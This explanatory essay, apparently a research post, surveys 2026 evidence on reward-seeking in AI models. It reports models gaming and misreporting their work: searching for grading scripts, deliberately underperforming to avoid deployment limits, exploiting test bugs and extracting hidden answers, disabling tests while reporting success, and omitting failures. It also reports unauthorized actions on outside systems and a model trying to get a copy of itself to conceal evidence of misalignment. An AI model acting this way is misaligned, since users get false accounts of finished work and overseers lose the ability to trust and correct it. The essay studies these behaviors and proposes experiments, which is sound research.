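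When they had the tools to do so, the o3 checkpoints searched for grading scripts in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts on the tests meant to elicit reward-seeking. These results don't meet Turner's condition about influencing the reward signal, because reading a grading script doesn't change it. Redwood's test-editing models come closer to meeting the condition, but only on one kind of coding task.

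The stricter version of his prediction also requires evidence that the behavior didn't come from stories about AI. The o3 checkpoints had been trained on writing about AI safety. In five of the tests that OpenAI examined, the model used the word "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", apparently as a general name for anything to do with safety or evaluation. Reinforcement learning increased the model's attention to graders, but the idea of an AI that serves its grader may have come from text it was trained on.

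The results therefore don't contradict Turner's prediction about reward optimizers. They count against a broader lesson some readers drew from his 2022 essay, that a model trained on reward has no particular reason to care where reward comes from. By the end of this run, o3's willingness to keep a promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader wanted.

### Plain questions and answers

None of the document experiments tested a disagreement between the grader and the user over a question with a right answer. The style choices were neutral by design, and the honesty tests were about promises and reports. The experiments therefore can't show whether o3 would write that 17 times 24 is 418, rather than 408, if it believed that its grader's answer key contained that misprint.

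The same method could test this. One copy of a model could read that a grader's answer key for history follows an outdated textbook while users want the modern dates. The other copy could read the reverse. A model that cared only about being correct would give the modern dates in both cases. If the first copy gave the outdated dates and the second did not, the model would be putting its grade ahead of being correct, at least on that subject.

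One test in OpenAI's study involves answering questions. In the first version, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will prevent its deployment, so it has a reason to get answers wrong on purpose. In the second, scoring below the threshold prevents deployment. Over the training run, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly only in the first version. The late checkpoint deliberately underperformed in 1.7 percent of attempts and the released o3 in 10.8 percent, while metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent.

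The released model underperformed in only about one attempt in ten, and the consequences for its deployment or its abilities seem to have been at least part of the reason. Underperforming for that reason fits neither a goal of accuracy nor a simple goal of high scores. The behavior got worse between the late checkpoint and release, a period that included safety training. The test also included information about what the model's score would lead to, which an ordinary question doesn't. No experiment on these checkpoints measured whether they would take extra computing power to improve their answers, which is the old fear about question-answering systems.

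## The models of 2026 in graded tasks and in ordinary use

The o3 checkpoints, which OpenAI had not yet given any safety training, followed their grader in tests designed to reveal this behavior. Most people use a model after its release, to fix a program or plan a trip, and nobody scores the result. A released model might pursue reward in all its work, or only when a task looks as though someone will grade it.

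### Cheating on METR's tasks

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had trouble testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated so often. METR was trying to estimate Sol's 50 percent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task that a model completes half the time, where the length is how long the task takes a person. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated:

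| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a reliable measure of Sol's abilities. It counts a model as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software.

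METR's scores had no effect on Sol's weights, so cheating earned the model no reward. Sol probably cheated because of a habit or motive it acquired in training. But METR warns that its prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the result doesn't show how Sol behaves everywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents in 2026 in which their models took unauthorized actions on outside computer systems during evaluations.

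METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

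### Unspoken thoughts about a grader

A model can take its grader into account without cheating or writing about the grader. Anthropic looked for such cases in its own models with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short English descriptions. These descriptions sometimes contain fabrications. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published with the model in May, describes a first attempt. Researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and translated the activity at 50 random tokens in each. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions were about a grader.

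In about 5 percent of the episodes, the descriptions mentioned a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's own text did. This figure could be too low, because if a model thinks about its grader at one token in 100, a sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60 percent of the time. False positives could also make it too high. If the method wrongly flagged one token in 1,000, and one flagged token was enough to count an episode, it would flag about 5 percent of episodes in which the model never thought about a grader. Anthropic has some evidence from other early experiments that the descriptions aren't simply invented, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

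A second classifier flagged 0.5 percent of the sample as episodes in which the model seemed to be adapting its behavior to exploit the grader. In some of these, the prompt had mentioned grading. These rates are averages over training and may not describe the released model.

Early in training, Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote down thoughts about how it would be graded. In one task, a user asked it to schedule a social media post and keep hashtags out of the main text. The model considered adding the business's signature by hand, then listed what "the grader probably checks", although nobody had mentioned a grader. In another, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date and didn't ask the user about the problem. Anthropic found this concerning because it implied that the model was prioritizing appearing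 to succeed over succeeding.

Anthropic did not see clear cases of this written reasoning in the final model, which also did well on tests of honesty. When researchers asked it to summarize a flawed coding session, it left out important failures 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.6 percent for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. However, a model that was good at guessing what a test rewards could also score well here. Anthropic acknowledges that the test sessions were shorter than many of the real sessions in which the problem occurs.

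### Suppressing the thought of a grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contains better evidence. The two models have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic studied another version, which differed from the final one in important ways. It divided coding environments into two groups by the risk that a model would exploit an AI grader. Unspoken thoughts about a grader were more common in the high-risk group, and thoughts about exploiting the grader occurred almost only there. Both became more frequent over training. Random errors by the translation tool wouldn't produce this pattern, and a simpler measure of the network's activity also differed between the two groups.

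The model thought about graders more in environments that people had classified as exploitable. Højmark and colleagues describe the model as increasingly tracking whether its environment can be exploited for reward. That goes slightly further than the measurements, because the model may have recognized some other feature of these environments, such as the type of work that AI graders usually judge.

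To test whether these thoughts affect behavior, Anthropic recorded the network's activity as it read "The Assistant is writing code:" and as it read a longer version in which the assistant was exploiting an AI judge. The difference between the two gives a direction associated with thinking about the judge. The researchers then used a technique called steering to push the model's activity in the opposite direction while it worked on high-risk tasks.

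Steering made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. The model's reward also fell, most of all when the researchers used the direction most specific to exploiting a judge's taste in style. Steering changed the programs much less than the model's presentation of them. Thoughts about a grader therefore helped produce these habits, but a model could have such thoughts and still respond with the same stock phrases every time, without working out what a particular grader likes.

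One transcript from Mythos 5 looks more like deliberate adjustment. The model found a finished solution in a project's version history, and the task didn't forbid using it. The model matched its work to that solution and justified the choice as ordinary engineering. According to the translation tool, the model was thinking that its reasoning had to look like good engineering practice and not just an attempt to match the grader. Its final report didn't mention the solution it had found.

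The version of the model that Anthropic studied seldom thought about graders during the company's everyday coding work. When the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits and the reward decreased, but thoughts about graders decreased only modestly. Something else about the training prompts must also encourage the habits. Anthropic didn't test whether strengthening thoughts about a grader would make the model cheat more.

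A different steering experiment suggests that some good behavior also depends on context. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's representations of being tested, the model became moderately more deceptive and left out important information more often. Steering in unrelated directions had a similar but smaller effect, and all the steering made the model's output worse, so only part of the change can come from the model no longer suspecting a test. Still, a model that cheats on a scored programming task and behaves especially well in an ethics test may in both cases be doing what it expects to score well.

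### Reflexes and the pursuit of reward

In an essay from late July or early August 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tries to explain how Sol could cheat so much on METR's tasks and still be useful. He writes that he uses Sol nearly every day and isn't sure he has ever seen it cheat. Many of his requests are open questions about software design that have no answer key, so a model that treated every request as a test would waste time looking for one.

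He distinguishes two possible results of training on reward. One is a reflex, which the model repeats whatever it learns about its situation. The other is a flexible pursuit of reward, in which the model works out what will score well and changes its behavior when the evidence changes. If every training environment had the same security hole, a model with a reflex would begin each job by running the command that exploited it, even on computers where the command always failed. A model that pursued reward would look for another way in after the command failed, as the models in the evaluation incidents did.

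Nostalgebraist thinks the everyday faults of current models are nearly all reflexes. His main example is Fable 5's writing style, including its habit of advertising its own virtue. When a user tells Fable that the habit doesn't work on them, it can agree and explain exactly why, but still has great difficulty stopping. This suggests a reflex, because a model whose goal was to seem virtuous to the user would try something else.

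The example is good evidence that Fable isn't adapting its style to win over the user. It is weaker evidence that Fable isn't pursuing reward, because a user's complaint gives little information about what a training grader rewards. A model could keep using these phrases because it believes a grader rewards them. Nostalgebraist partly anticipates this. He points out that any grader trying to measure the user's satisfaction would see that the user was annoyed, so the habit must come from a cruder grader. Testing whether the model is still trying to please that cruder grader would require changing what the model believes about it.

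He suggests that flexible pursuit appears mainly in what he calls graded episodes, such as a benchmark question or a hacking contest with a score. These should be easy for a model to recognize, because their designers usually want it to know what counts as success. Designers of tests for misbehavior instead try to make the tests look like ordinary use.

Nostalgebraist reports that when he gives Claude a task and a score to raise, it finds solutions that score well but miss the point. When he gives it the same scoring guide and asks it to use the guide only to understand what he wants, the solutions may score slightly lower but are much closer to what he had in mind. He calls this evidence anecdotal and says he doesn't know whether his hypothesis about graded episodes is true.

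### Long jobs and hard-to-check work

Other users have had worse experiences. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while implying that they had finished. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper's results and run further tests, it often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning it. On very difficult, long, unsupervised tasks, the models quite often cheated and didn't make this clear in their reports.

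Greenblatt calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He expects that it comes mostly from training that rewarded work for looking good on tasks that are hard to check. He concedes that his usage is unusual and makes these problems more common. He suspects that a patchwork of drives causes much or most of the behavior, and he doesn't think the models have coherent misaligned goals. His view is close to that of nostalgebraist, who cites Greenblatt's examples as reflexes because it is the surface behavior that persists.

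Some details fit that description poorly. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the models made up new excuses, such as saying they had left it for later or had no time, although there was no time limit. They were much more responsive when a human user hinted that something needed doing. A fixed reflex wouldn't vary so much with the audience. On the other hand, when asked directly whether it had followed all its instructions, a model typically admitted at once that it hadn't, which a model determined to appear successful would avoid.

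Bronson Schoen, a researcher on the study of metagaming in o3, replied to nostalgebraist in the comments. He called the thesis empirically wrong and said it relied too heavily on one person's experience. In his view, most people who use models for everyday coding see them hack their rewards fairly regularly. He also pointed to experiments in which o3 changed its behavior according to what it believed its grader wanted, which counts as pursuit rather than reflex under nostalgebraist's own definition.

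Nostalgebraist answered that he already believed models adapt to what they think graders want, and that he had found the experiments very interesting and cited them in his essay. He also found it plausible that people often see reward hacking in ordinary coding, and said this was consistent with behavior that depends on context. Schoen thought this claim was much weaker than the one the essay had seemed to make. He accepted as reasonable a version in which reward-seeking is less common, and perhaps different in kind, in ordinary use. He also agreed that researchers' concepts for describing this behavior are crude.

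They still disagreed about how a model becomes useful outside graded tasks. Nostalgebraist was struck by how good Sol is at software design, which he thought nobody could train directly with a reliable grader. He took this to mean that skill had spread further than misbehavior. Schoen replied that the companies probably do train it directly, by having AI graders score designs against detailed criteria. Another commenter added that if those graders are hard to fool and the prompts resemble real requests, the easiest way to earn reward may be to do what the user wants. A model could then look helpful in ordinary use while pursuing reward.

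Other commenters suspected that problems depended on whether the work was short and supervised or long and unsupervised. One described leaving a model to work until several hundred tests passed. It reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests as impossible and written special cases into the program to pass ten others. The same person saw few problems when checking in often. Greenblatt's essay supports this explanation, since he expects fewer problems when people work closely with the model. But a long job with hundreds of tests also resembles a graded episode much more than a conversation does, so these reports fit both explanations.

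Company monitoring covers far more use than any one person's experience. In a report on the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that a group of flagged actions occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at some independent goal. At a rate of 0.01 percent, about one in ten jobs that take 1,000 completions would still contain such an action. Monitoring for serious misconduct may also miss the overselling that Greenblatt describes, and the aim of finishing a task doesn't show whether a model does so because the user wants it done or because finished tasks score well.

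If models do behave differently in graded and ordinary work, it is still unclear how worrying that is. Nostalgebraist finds it encouraging that a model trained so heavily on scores can still behave well with its users. Greenblatt points out that companies choose training methods whose models behave well in use. If training also rewards hacking, that choice favors models that exploit graders in training without showing it afterwards. A schemer would behave this way, but so would a harmless model that had learned to treat graded and ordinary work differently.

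### One request in two settings

An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the setting and the evidence about the grader independently. Suppose a model is asked how many tiles are in 17 rows of 24, either as question 12 of an automatically scored test or by someone tiling a floor. Researchers could measure how often the model ends its answer by declaring that it followed the instructions, one of the habits that Anthropic reduced by steering.

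They could then borrow the method of Højmark and colleagues and train two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy would read that graders like such declarations and users dislike them, and the other would read the reverse. These invented percentages show how often the model would make the declaration under four different dispositions:

| Disposition | Test, grader likes it | Test, grader dislikes it | Ordinary request, grader likes it | Ordinary request, grader dislikes it |
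|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex in every setting | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Reflex that signs of grading set off | 80 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Pursuit of reward in every setting | 80 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Pursuit of reward in tests, service to users elsewhere | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

The first column is the same in every row, so running only the test with a grader that liked declarations would not show which disposition the model had. If the grader likes declarations, changing only the setting would not distinguish the second row from the fourth. Højmark and colleagues varied the beliefs, while Anthropic's rewritten prompts and nostalgebraist's scoring guide mainly varied the setting. The new experiment would vary both.

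On Nostalgebraist's account, a habit of style should produce one of the first two rows, and flexible behavior, such as searching for an answer key, should produce something like the fourth. The researchers would therefore need to test both kinds of behavior. They could also tell the copies that the automatic grader accepts only 418. A model that wrote 418 in the test and told the person who needed floor tiles to buy 408 would be giving up a correct answer for a score, but only where it expected to be scored.

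The two requests would have to match in length, difficulty and the amount of human supervision, since any of these might explain a difference. The researchers could then repeat the comparison on long jobs that the model does alone, where Greenblatt and several commenters saw the most cheating. If, in both settings, the model followed the grader on long jobs but not on short ones, the commenters who blamed a lack of supervision would have the better explanation.
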